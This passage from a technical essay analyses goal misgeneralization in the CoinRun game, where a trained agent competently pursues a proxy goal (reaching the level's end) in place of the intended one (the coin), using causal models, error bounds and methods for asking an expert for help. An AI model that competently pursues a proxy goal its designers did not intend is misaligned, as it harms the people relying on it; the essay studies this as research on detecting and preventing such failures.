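This is evidence for treating the agent's input as closer to the layout than to the full screen, which would make the change concept shift. It doesn't prove that the features contained nothing about the coin, because a policy can fail to use information that is hard to extract, and Langosco and colleagues' results suggest that their agent had kept some information about the coin. A safer conclusion is that the features contained little about the coin that a policy could easily learn to use.

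*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask an expert for help across 19 environments, including grid mazes, Procgen games and robotic manipulation tasks. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability worked surprisingly well. Methods based on the agent's output scores clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19. When the researchers trained policies with access to the test environment and the expert, those that included the raw observation did better in 15 of the 19 than those that used only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This last result fits the earlier finding about the coin, but their version of CoinRun changed the levels' difficulty, not the coin's position, so it mostly tests for capability failures.

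Danesh and colleagues' way of choosing a threshold has a similar limitation. The agent has no access to deployment levels or to the expert during training, so they simulate both. A deliberately undertrained agent stands in for the agent in deployment, and the fully trained agent stands in for the expert. This usually predicted well which policy would do best. But an undertrained agent on the original levels models only incompetence. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal behaves perfectly on those levels, so the simulation contains no examples of its failure.

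Pavel Czempin led a 2026 follow-up that returned to moving the coin. This time, once the agent asked for help, the expert kept control for the rest of the episode. Plaut reports that two simple methods did best. One asks when the probability of the agent's most likely action falls below a threshold. The other asks with a fixed probability at each time step, so an agent that has spent longer on a level is more likely to have asked. Deep SVDD and a method using an ensemble of networks did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to hand it to the expert.

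Asking for help with a fixed probability at every step succeeds in CoinRun because the agent faces no penalty for reaching the wall, as Plaut acknowledges. The agent can pursue the wrong goal, fail to finish the level and get help afterwards. If the wall were deadly, waiting to see whether the level had ended would be a bad strategy. Plaut suggests making the wall deadly in a future experiment.

Asking for help also has theoretical support. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that can query a mentor and tries to do nearly as well as the mentor at avoiding irreparable errors. The paper assumes "local generalization", meaning that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is probably also safe in similar ones. Whether this assumption is useful in the five-position example depends on how similarity is measured.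 Two screens with the same layout may differ by only a few yellow pixels, but the correct destination is 5 for one and 3 for the other. A measure that counts matching pixels would treat them as nearly identical, and an agent using it might not ask. The measure has to give the coin's position far more weight than the coin's small share of the pixels would suggest.

### Detecting a change that separates two goals

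According to Plaut, anomaly detection performed poorly because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those the methods usually have to detect. A more sensitive detector might fix this, but it would still not distinguish changes that matter from those that don't.

In a different deployment distribution for the five-position example, the coin is always in cell 5, but every layout is one that training could not produce. Anyone shown a level from an equal mixture of training and deployment could tell with certainty which it came from, so the input shift is 1 bit, the maximum. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end still coincide on every level, and the agent that always goes to cell 5 never fails. In the original deployment distribution, the input shift is only 0.61 bits, but the goals differ on 80% of the levels. The size of the input shift is therefore a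 poor guide to whether the agent's goal will cause failures.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that produce the same behaviour in training but not outside it. To establish that a new level separates two such goals, a designer has to compare the behaviour each would produce there. A two-sample test or an anomaly detector can't do this, because it compares only observations. A designer who can name the likely proxy can make the comparison directly, by checking whether the coin and the end of the level are in the same place. But that designer could also train the agent on levels that separate the two goals.

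Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three. The robot can recognize from the vase that the situation is unfamiliar, but it still has to ask someone whether the vase matters. In the five-position example, an agent that asked whenever the coin was outside cell 5 would ask on 80% of the deployment levels. Each request would prevent a failure if Ana were answering, but the requests would be unnecessary if Ben were, because he would reply "cell 5" every time.

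## Finding the causal mechanism that changed

Covariate, label and concept shift describe how the data changed, but different changes in the world can have the same effect on the data. A causal model makes those changes in the world easier to tell apart. It specifies which variables directly cause which others, and it gives each variable a mechanism, the rule or distribution that generates it from its direct causes. A distribution shift is then a change to one or more mechanisms, which researchers call an intervention.

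*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes shifts in this way. Richens and Everitt's slides for a talk on the paper give the example of a medical assistant that learned to diagnose people from their symptoms and treatments. In its training data, people took painkillers when they felt ill. A new user always takes them, because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. The mechanism that determines who takes painkillers has changed, but diseases still cause the same symptoms. The assistant may misdiagnose the user if it treats the painkillers as a sign that the user has just fallen ill.

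Adapting to a shift should be easier if most mechanisms stay the same. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) assume that a shift often changes only a few mechanisms in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a tutorial from the Causal Incentives Working Group.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, use the direction of cause and effect to infer which part of P(X,Y) should stay fixed. They assume that a mechanism is independent of the distribution of its inputs, so a cause becoming more common is no reason to expect it to produce its effect differently. Their example is the splicing of genetic sequences, where the basic machinery may be the same across species even though the sequences differ.

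When X causes Y, P(Y|X) is the mechanism, so a change in P(X) should produce covariate shift. When Y causes X, P(X|Y) is the mechanism, so a change in P(Y) should produce label shift. Schölkopf and colleagues call the second kind of task anticausal prediction, because the predictor infers a cause from its effect. In handwriting recognition, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7.

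The right response to a shift can depend on the causal direction. In the flu example, 18% of summer patients have a fever, and half of those have flu. Suppose a doctor learns only that 50% of patients now have a fever. If fever caused flu, a feverish patient would still have a 50% chance of having flu. But flu causes fever, so the rise implies that half of all patients now have flu, and a feverish patient has a 90% chance of having it. The summer data alone fit either direction. Richens and Everitt therefore say that adapting to a shift contains a hidden causal discovery problem, in which the learner has to work out what causes what.

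### The coin's position in CoinRun

Apart from the agent's policy, the five-position example has four mechanisms:

| Variable | Mechanism in training | Mechanism in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Drawn from P(L) | The same |
| Coin's cell | Always 5 | Each cell with probability 0.2 |
| Screen | Shows the layout and the coin | The same |
| Reward | 1 if the agent goes to the coin's cell, otherwise 0 | The same |

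Only the mechanism that determines the coin's cell changes. The same is true of the real CoinRun experiment, where Langosco and colleagues moved the coin but didn't change how the screen is drawn, the game's physics or the reward function.

This single change can count as covariate, label or concept shift, depending on the choice of X and Y. Label shift is the most natural description by Schölkopf and colleagues' reasoning, because the coin's cell causes what the screen shows. Covariate shift also holds, because the screen always shows where the coin is. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that even under covariate shift, a learner with limited data may learn a simple function that fits well only where training inputs are common, such as "go to cell 5".

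The causal model also distinguishes all three designers, which the categories could not do. Clara changes her mind before deployment, so both the coin's position and the reward mechanism change. For Ana and Ben, only the coin's position changes, so both have covariate shift. But the coin's position causes the reward in Ana's model and not in Ben's, so moving the coin matters only to Ana. Unfortunately, Ana's and Ben's models fit the training data equally well.

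### Unfaithful training data

Carey and colleagues base their explanation of CoinRun on this ambiguity. A distribution is faithful to a causal graph if the causal connections in the graph all show up as statistical dependences. The coin's position is a cause of the reward, but it never varies in training, and nothing can correlate with a constant. The training distribution is therefore "unfaithful". Carey and colleagues then argue as follows:

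1. Causal discovery methods infer causes from statistical dependences, so they cannot learn the causal graph from an unfaithful distribution.
2. An agent that copes with a large enough set of shifts must have learned the causal graph.
3. An agent trained on these levels therefore cannot generalize robustly.

The coin's position might vary a little if the levels differed in length. But as long as the coin and the end of the level moved together, the data would not show which one caused the reward.

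The effect of randomizing a few levels fits this explanation. When the coin's position varies independently of the end of the level in even 2% of the training levels, the data contain evidence of the causal connection, and Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin far more often after such training.

### Richens and Everitt's theorem

The second step of the argument relies on a theorem by Richens and Everitt about a causal model with one node for the agent's decision and one for its utility, the quantity the agent is meant to maximize. An intervention is "local" if it changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting the coin's cell to 3 or moving an object one place to the left. A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random. Moving the coin to a random cell is a mixture of five local interventions, each with probability 0.2.

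Suppose an agent has an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions on the environment. Then, for almost all models that meet the theorem's assumptions, these policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the utility. A second theorem shows that if each policy's expected utility is within δ of the best achievable, the policies determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

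The theorems have these main assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects the utility directly, not by changing the environment.
- At least one shift changes which policy is optimal.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function.

"Almost all" leaves out finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but never its average.

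The proof looks for the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose that 2% of the training levels are randomized, so the generator puts the coin in cell 5 with probability 0.984 and in cell 3 with probability 0.004. Now blank the screen, and tell the agent that someone has moved the coin to cell 3 with probability q and otherwise left it alone. An optimal agent goes to cell 5 when q is small and to cell 3 when q is large. The two choices are equally good when

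q = (1 − q)(0.984 − 0.004), so q ≈ 0.495

An observer who sees the agent switch there can calculate that the two probabilities differ by 0.98. An agent that always switches at the right point must have this information in some form.

The form that the agent's causal model takes is a separate question. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the theorem concerns only behaviour. Someone could reconstruct a causal model by querying the agent, but this would not show that the agent uses such a model internally. The post also describes it as unnatural for the agent to receive the intervention as an input, since real agents have to detect changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge necessary for the easier task is also necessary for the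 harder one. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) drops the requirement that the agent know the shift. Its planner assigns probabilities to the possible states of the environment and to the possible shifts.

### Applying the theorem to CoinRun

The real CoinRun does not meet the first assumption, because the agent's jumps change its position, which affects whether it reaches the coin. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove an extension and show how to apply it to sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state.

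The five-position agent meets the first assumption because it only picks a cell. Whether it meets the second depends on how we model its input. If the agent receives the coin's cell directly, going to the coin is optimal wherever the coin is, so no shift changes the optimal policy. If the agent receives a screen with its own mechanism, a shift could make the screen show the coin one cell to the left of its true position, and the optimal policy would change. But the theorem would then be about agents that can also handle misleading screens, which is much more than the designers of CoinRun wanted.

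A more serious difficulty is that the theorem takes the utility function as given, whereas in CoinRun the training data don't determine whether the reward depends on the coin. One could treat the reward as an environment variable and set the utility equal to it. The agent's decision would then affect the utility through the environment, which violates the first assumption, so the argument would need an extension like Ceriscioli and Mohan's. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that must generalize to new goals, but its results don't show how an agent could infer an ambiguous goal from its training rewards.

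We can reach much the same conclusion more simply, without the theorem. Ana's and Ben's reward functions agree on every training level, so no training method that uses only these levels and rewards can guarantee that the agent will satisfy its designer both if Ana designed it and if Ben did.

### Competence and the choice of proxy

Even if we accept the argument from unfaithfulness, it shows only that some shift must make the agent fail, not that moving the coin must. A network with a strong tendency to head for small, distinctive objects might learn to go to the coin even though the coin never moved in training. It would then succeed in deployment and fail under some other shift. The phrase "Generalisation impossible" in Carey and colleagues' slides is therefore too strong for what happened in CoinRun.

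Unfaithfulness also doesn't explain why the agent remains competent. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a grid world that resembles CoinRun causally, because in training the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. The agent's policy is a readable decision tree, which shows that the agent has not learned the general goal. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. They present this as goal misgeneralization, but capability failure is a better description because a stuck agent is not competently pursuing anything. One likely reason for the difference is that this agent trained on a single arrangement of the grid, while the CoinRun agent could learn robust skills from 100,000 varied levels.

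The unfaithful training data alone also doesn't explain which proxy is learned. The actor and the critic in CoinRun learned from the same data, but the actor's proxy was moving right and the critic's was being near the end wall. The difference must come from something else, such as what each part was trained to do or the inductive bias of the network.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far an observer can predict an agent's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in training. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training and chooses the action it expects to be best. They prove when the observer can rule out an action after an intervention.

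Take the five-position example, ignore the layout, and suppose that someone moves the coin to cell 3. Let p be the probability that the coin was in cell 3 in training. When the coin is in cell 3, going there always earns the reward and going to cell 5 never does. Bellot and colleagues' condition for ruling out cell 5 then reduces to

p − (1 − p) > 0

so the coin must have been in cell 3 in more than half the training levels. As p approaches zero, the left-hand side approaches −1, its lowest possible value, and the observer can't rule out any action.

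With 2% of the levels randomized, p is only 0.4%, so the observer still can't rule out cell 5. The condition is this strict because it allows for hidden causes that affect both the coin's position and the reward. An observer who knew that the generator placed the coin independently of everything else could predict more, as the improvement in the real agents suggests.

### Causal confusion

A rival explanation of such failures starts from causes that the model cannot observe. A model is causally confused if it is wrong about which parts of its environment cause which. Suppose someone tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny, and a model observes the shorts and the ice cream but not the weather. If the person is wearing shorts, the chance of an ice cream is 90% when it is sunny and 25% when it is not. Then

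P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 × s + 0.25 × (1 − s)

where s is the share of days with shorts that are sunny. If s is 80%, the result is 77%. If s is 20%, the result is 38%. A model that moves from the first climate to the second therefore meets concept shift, even though the person's habits in any given weather are the same.

More data will not necessarily help. A model trained on equal numbers of shorts-wearing days from both climates would predict 57.5%, which is wrong for both. The model would need to observe the weather, or at least know which climate each example came from. Causal confusion can also lead to a wrong goal. A system rewarded for selling ice cream might become very good at persuading people to wear shorts, which would not sell any more ice cream.

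A large neural network may have ways around this problem. It could infer the weather from other clues, such as whether people are wearing sunscreen. A language model could also learn both the correlation and the true cause from texts in which people explain causes. But several different hidden variables may fit the same data, and without experiments or information about where each example came from, the network may be unable to tell which is right. A model that can repeat a causal explanation also may not use it reliably in unfamiliar situations. Further training in deployment could correct the confusion or just teach the model the correlations that hold in the new environment.

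In the five-position example, the coin's position corresponds to the weather, because it determines whether reaching the end earns a reward. Unlike the weather, the coin is visible on the screen, so its position is unobserved only for the parts of the network that act on a representation that omits the coin.

The effect of randomizing 2% of the levels helps to decide between the two explanations. If the agent couldn't see the coin, going to cell 5 would still be its best policy, so the randomized levels would not help. They helped a great deal, because the coin was visible and the agent now had a reason to use it. Unfaithful training data therefore explain CoinRun better than an unobserved cause does. An unobserved cause is the better explanation when the input lacks the relevant information, however varied the training.

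Retraining only the last layer of a network sometimes removes its reliance on a misleading correlation, because the earlier layers already represent the right feature. This may not work for the CoinRun agent, because Trinh and her colleagues found that a policy for asking for help could not easily learn to use the coin from the agent's internal features.

### Spurious correlation as a category of its own

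Many machine-learning researchers would call the link between the coin and the end of the level a spurious correlation. This is not one of the three statistical categories, but Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, treat it as a kind of shift in its own right. They describe each image by attributes, such as shape and colour, and assume that the process that turns attributes into images stays the same. Only the distribution of the attributes changes, in one of three basic ways:

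- Spurious correlation: two attributes correlate in training but not in testing. For example, most training hearts are red and most training ellipses are blue.
- Low-data drift: some values of an attribute are much rarer in training than in testing.
- Unseen data shift: some values never occur in training. At least two other values must occur, so that the model has a chance to learn to ignore the attribute.

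If we describe whole levels in the five-position example, the coin's cell has only one value in training, so it cannot correlate with anything. It also fails the condition for unseen data shift. Spurious correlation fits if we instead describe individual cells by two attributes, whether the cell contains the coin and whether it is the last cell. These always agree in training. In deployment, each cell contains the coin 20% of the time, so the attributes are independent. Randomizing 2% of the training levels makes the coin's position a case of low-data drift, because the coin is then occasionally in cells 1 to 4, but much less often than in deployment.

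This description has the advantage of identifying the two things that stopped coinciding, which in CoinRun are the intended goal and a proxy for it. The term "covariate shift" doesn't identify either of them.

Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods on six image datasets. To study spurious correlation, they kept all the correlated training images and added different numbers of uncorrelated ones, much as Langosco and colleagues added levels with randomly placed coins. The most consistent method was CycleGAN, a neural network that can change one attribute of an image and preserve the rest. In CoinRun, this would mean moving the end of the level without moving the coin, so the designer would already have to suspect that the agent might confuse the two. Across all three shifts, pretraining and data augmentation often helped, but no method was best on every dataset.

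### Causal features and generalization

If models fail because they rely on misleading correlations, one possible remedy is to give them only features that cause the label. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and voting. Each task had several domains, such as different groups of people, so a model could be trained on some and tested on others. Nastl and Hardt used existing research to choose a strict set of causal features and a broader set of arguably causal ones. For example, of the 25 features for predicting diabetes, four were clearly causal, including education and former smoking, and six were anticausal, such as high blood pressure.

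In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the training domains and new ones, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, models that used only the strictly causal features often did little more than predict the most common label. In all five tasks with anticausal features, adding them improved accuracy in new domains. Causal learning methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

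Nastl and Hardt found one exception in their robustness checks, which was predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Removing the feature for the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in the new domain, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of answering correctly.

Nastl and Hardt say their findings don't contradict causal theory. The theory guarantees the best worst-case performance under arbitrarily large interventions on the features if the data include all the direct causes of the label and the label's mechanism stays fixed. Their results suggest that ordinary tabular datasets rarely meet these conditions.

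Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the supposedly causal features were unstable. They examined three tasks with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal or arguably causal showed the largest concept shifts, while many other features showed little or none. They conclude that either the classification was wrong or unmeasured variables were influencing both the features and the label.

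They also ran a simulation in which causal features do help. The label was

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is a causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, a and b are fixed coefficients, and s is 1 in training. If s was still 1 in testing, a linear model with all the features did better than one with x alone. If s became −1, so that the relation between r and y reversed, the model with x alone did better.

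The simulation shows that causal features can help when the other correlations change enough, but it was designed so that those correlations would reverse. The paper's criticism of the real datasets supports a practical conclusion close to Nastl and Hardt's. Experts who choose causal features from the available data can't assume those features will remain reliable, because the experts may be mistaken and the data may be missing some causes.

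The shift in CoinRun is much larger than the shifts in most of these tables. Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all the features works well when the domains contain the same cases in different proportions, because the best predictor in one domain is then the best in the others. The five-position example doesn't meet this condition without randomized levels in training, since 80% of the deployment levels never occur there. With 2% randomized levels, it does, and going to the coin is the best policy in both training and deployment.

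Choosing the right feature would not be enough. If the coin were always in cell 5 during training, an agent would learn nothing about what to do when the coin is in cells 1 to 4, even if its only input were the coin's cell, the one variable in the level that causes the reward.

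## What an error bound says about a proxy goal

A designer who knows what changed between training and deployment may still want to know how badly an agent could do as a result. Learning theorists have proved upper bounds on a model's error in deployment, based on its error in training and a measure of how much the two distributions differ. The best-known bound holds in the five-position example, but it is the same for an agent that goes to the coin and an agent that always goes to cell 5.

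### Deriving the bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound for predictors with two possible labels, such as a spam filter that learns from some people's email and then has to work on someone else's. Let H be the set of predictors that the training algorithm can choose from. For every h in H,

ε_deployment(h) ≤ ε_training(h) + ½ d + λ

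- ε_training(h) and ε_deployment(h) are the probabilities that h gives the wrong label to a random input from training or from deployment.
- d is the HΔH-divergence. Take any two predictors in H and compare how often they disagree with each other in training and in deployment. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair produces, so half of it lies between 0 and 1.
- λ is the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single predictor in H achieves. Call that predictor h*.

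The proof takes three steps. Write ε(h, h*) for how often h and h* disagree. If h is wrong about an input, either h* is wrong about it too or the two disagree, so

ε_deployment(h) ≤ ε_deployment(h*) + ε_deployment(h, h*)

By the definition of the divergence, h and h* can disagree at most ½ d more often in deployment than in training:

ε_deployment(h, h*) ≤ ε_training(h, h*) + ½ d

If they disagree about a training input, at least one of them is wrong about it:

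ε_training(h, h*) ≤ ε_training(h) + ε_training(h*)

Combining the three lines gives the bound, because the two errors of h* add up to λ. The same steps work with five destinations instead of two labels, as long as every wrong destination counts as one error.

One can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. In the five-position example, the best classifier predicts "deployment" whenever the coin is outside cell 5. It misclassifies no training levels and 20% of deployment levels. Half the divergence is 1 minus the sum of these error rates, or 1 − (0 + 0.2) = 0.8.

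With a finite sample, Ben-David and colleagues add a term to the bound that grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible H is. With 100,000 unlabelled levels from each setting and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.2 for a VC dimension of 10. For a VC dimension of a million it is more than 60, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The calculations below use the exact distributions, so they don't need this term.

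### Three policies with the same bound

Suppose that the agent gets 1 for reaching the coin, −1 for arriving at a cell without it and 0 for staying where it is. Consider three policies:

- Go to the coin.
- Go right: always go to cell 5.
- Go right or freeze: go to cell 5 if the coin is there, and otherwise do not move.

All three go to cell 5 in every training level, so their training error is 0. In deployment, any two of them act differently on the 80% of levels where the coin is elsewhere, so half the divergence is 0.8. Adding more policies to H would not raise this value, because no set of levels changes in probability by more than 0.8. λ is 0 because going to the coin is correct in both settings.

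| Policy | Bound on deployment error | Actual deployment error | Average deployment return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Go right or freeze | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Going to the coin is a success, going right is goal misgeneralization, and freezing is a capability failure. The bound is correct for all three policies and exact for two of them, but it does not separate the two failures. Neither do the actual error rates, which count arriving at the wrong cell and not arriving at all as the same mistake. Measured by return, the agent that competently goes right does more harm here than the one that freezes.

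The three bounds are equal because the training error is the only term that depends on the policy. Any two policies that do equally well in training get the same bound, even if they behave differently in deployment. A bound of this form will therefore rarely distinguish a proxy goal from the intended goal.

The proof also contains a more informative quantity, the rate at which h disagrees with h* in deployment. If h* is going to the coin, this rate is 0 for the policy that goes to the coin and 0.8 for the other two. But to use it, a designer has to know which policy is correct in deployment. For Ben, who wants the agent to reach the end of the level, h* is going right, so the rate is 0 for going right and 0.8 for going to the coin.

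The bound is 0.8 for Ana, Ben and Clara. Ben-David and colleagues do not assume that the labelling rule stays the same, so their result also covers Clara, who changes her mind about the goal. The bound therefore applies more widely than importance weighting, but one cannot tell from its value whether a case is covariate shift or concept shift.

Randomizing 2% of the training levels barely changes the bound. The policy of going right then has a training error of 0.016, and half the divergence falls to 0.784. The bound is therefore 0.784 for going to the coin and 0.8 for the other two policies, even though the policies now differ on 1,600 of every 100,000 training levels.

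Johansson and colleagues propose a bound that makes better use of such data. Where training inputs are common enough, it uses importance weights. Elsewhere it assumes the largest possible loss. For a policy with access to the whole screen, their bound is

ε_deployment(h) ≤ weighted training error + M × uncovered share

where M is the largest possible loss, here 1, and the uncovered share is the extra probability that deployment gives to inputs that are too rare in training. Without randomized levels, the uncovered share is 0.8 and all three policies again get a bound of 0.8. With 2% randomized levels and a low enough threshold for "common enough", the uncovered share is 0, and the bounds are 0, 0.8 and 0.8. These are the exact deployment errors.

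Johansson and colleagues also show that a small distance between distributions can be misleading. They construct two problems. In the first, the training data cover every deployment input, so a learner can find the right rule. The second lacks this coverage and a learner can't reliably solve it, yet its distance is smaller by a common measure.

### Moving the error into λ

The bound also applies to a network's representation, if H contains only the policies the network can compute from the features it keeps. Suppose the network keeps the layout and drops the coin. The layouts have the same distribution in training and deployment, so the divergence is 0. But no policy based only on the layout can find the coin in more than 20% of deployment levels, so λ is now 0.8.

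| Features the network keeps | Half the divergence | λ | Bound for going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and coin's cell | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Layout, and whether the coin is in cells 4–5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Layout only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Going right has the same actual error in every row. In the middle row, the best policy goes to cell 5 if the coin is in cell 4 or 5 and otherwise guesses among cells 1 to 3. This policy makes no errors in training but is wrong in 60% of deployment levels. The bound for going right is 1.2, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

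Johansson and colleagues prove that discarding information can never raise the divergence or lower λ. A designer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled levels but cannot observe λ. A designer who monitored only the training error and the divergence would see both at zero for the agent that had discarded the coin.

Some training methods reduce this divergence by training a network both to label the training data correctly and to make training and deployment inputs indistinguishable in its representation. In the five-position example, the coin's position is the only difference between the two sets of levels, so such a method would encourage the network to discard that information. The training reward would not counteract this, because an agent can get the full reward in training without knowing anything about the coin.

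*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 for those above −½. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 for those below 1½. The rule "answer 1 between −½ and 1½" is right in both settings, so λ is 0. If the representation adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every deployment input, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but each point has opposite labels in the two settings. With this representation, any predictor's error rates in training and deployment add up to 1, so a predictor that is perfect in training is always wrong in deployment.

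Zhao and colleagues also prove that some error is unavoidable if a representation is the same in both settings but the label frequencies are not:

ε_training + ε_deployment ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)²

D_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two label distributions, and D_Z is the same distance between the two distributions of the representation. The result applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. In the five-position example, let the label be whether the correct destination is cell 5. D_Y squared is then 0.61, which is the information, in bits, that the label provides about whether a level came from training or deployment. If the network keeps only the layout, D_Z is 0 and the errors must add up to at least 0.305. This bound is far below the true minimum of 0.8, but it proves that the agent must fail without our having to examine any particular policy.

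In digit-recognition experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy on the new dataset rose for fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept rising. Johansson and colleagues removed some digits from the deployment data and found that the method did worse as they removed more. But when they kept the learned representation and retrained only the final classifier on deployment labels, accuracy was almost as high as with full training on those labels. The representation had therefore kept most of the necessary information, and λ had probably stayed small.

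This means information may be lost, but won't always be. However, a digit classifier has to keep information about the digit's shape to succeed in training, while the CoinRun agent can succeed without keeping information about the coin. The digit experiments may therefore underestimate the danger for an agent whose training rewards fit a proxy goal.

More training data of the same kind may not help. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) studies ridge regression, which fits a linear relation while penalizing large coefficients. Suppose the relation between input and label is 40% as strong in deployment as in training. Without any training data, the model predicts zero and its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, in units where the training relation has strength 1. With unlimited data, it learns the training relation perfectly, and its squared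 error in deployment is 0.6² = 0.36. In the paper's simplest setting, where all input features vary equally, more data help only if the relation keeps more than half its strength.

Unlabelled deployment levels may not help to estimate λ. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) show in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* that when the input causes the label, unlabelled deployment inputs carry no information about P(Y|X) in deployment. They can help when the label causes the input, if the general form of the distributions is known. The level and the designer's rule determine whether a destination earns a reward, so more unlabelled levels cannot show whether the rule is Ana's or Ben's. A designer with enough labelled deployment levels to estimate λ could use them to measure the agent's error directly.

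### Action errors in longer tasks

In the five-position example, each episode is a single choice, but a real CoinRun agent takes many actions in each level. One could label every state with the action the intended policy would take and count how often the agent differs, but this count can be a poor predictor of the outcome. Suppose a level takes ten steps. One agent misses one jump and dies without getting the reward. Another hesitates for one step, then reaches the coin and gets the reward. Both have an action error of about 10%.

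Goal misgeneralization may involve very few wrong actions. Suppose the coin is on a ledge near the agent's route, and the agent would have to change 3 of its 100 actions to collect it. An agent that runs past the coin has an action error of 3% but misses the coin every time.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, relate action errors to outcomes for an agent that learns by imitating an expert. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, and suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the agent's action differs from the expert's, measured in the states that the expert visits. Then

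agent's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the agent is in the same states as the expert. If the agent makes a mistake with probability ε_t in the expert's states at step t, the probability that its first mistake comes at that step is at most ε_t. After that, it can lose at most 1 per step, so at most T in total. Summing over all steps, the expected loss is at most T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T), which is T²ε.

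With an action error of 1%, the bound on the extra cost is 1 out of a possible 10 in a 10-step task. In a 100-step task, the bound is 100 out of a possible 100, so it provides no guarantee.

The bound grows so quickly because ε measures mistakes only in states that the expert visits. A mistake can take the agent to other states, where the bound uses the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives a similar reason why some dependence on task length may be unavoidable: fitting an expert's data establishes a match between agent and expert only near the expert's own trajectories. Ross and Bagnell propose two algorithms that train over several episodes of interaction, so that the agent's behaviour can affect which states it trains on.

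This would not help if the coin never moved in training, because the expert's actions could still fit both goals. The bound also assumes that the expert visits the same distribution of states in training and deployment. In the five-position example, where T is 1, going right has an ε of 0 on the training levels and 0.8 on the deployment levels.

Compounding mistakes also explain capability failures better than they explain goal misgeneralization. An imitator that drifts into unfamiliar states may stop doing anything sensible. The CoinRun agent learned from rewards in the states its own actions led to, and it still handled the obstacles when the coin moved, so its failure was not an accumulation of small mistakes.

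### Using return as the loss

An obvious reply is that the loss should depend on the return, not on the number of wrong actions. This solves the problem of the missed jump. Treat a whole level as the input, and let the loss be the policy's regret, the shortfall of its return from the best achievable return. If the regret on any level is between 0 and M, then

average deployment regret ≤ average training regret + M × V

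where V is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that training and deployment give to any set of levels. The formula holds because at most a share V of the levels has to change to turn one distribution into the other, and each changed level can add at most M. It assumes that the policy would get the same return on a given level in either setting.

In the five-position example, V is 0.8 and M is 2, because the best return is 1 and the worst is −1. Any policy with no regret in training therefore has an average regret of at most 1.6 in deployment, which means an average return of at least −0.6. The actual average regret is 0 for the policy that goes to the coin, 1.6 for the one that goes right, and 0.8 for the one that goes right or freezes.

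This is a useful limit on harm, and a designer can improve it without knowing which goal the agent has learned. For example, a safety mechanism that stopped the agent before it reached a wrong cell would reduce M to 1 and guarantee a return of at least 0.2. If the penalty for reaching a wrong cell were 100 instead of 1, M would be 101 and the bound on average regret would be 80.8. In the real CoinRun, most test levels have the coin where training never put it, so V is probably close to 1. The agent could then lose nearly all of the 10 points without exceeding the bound.

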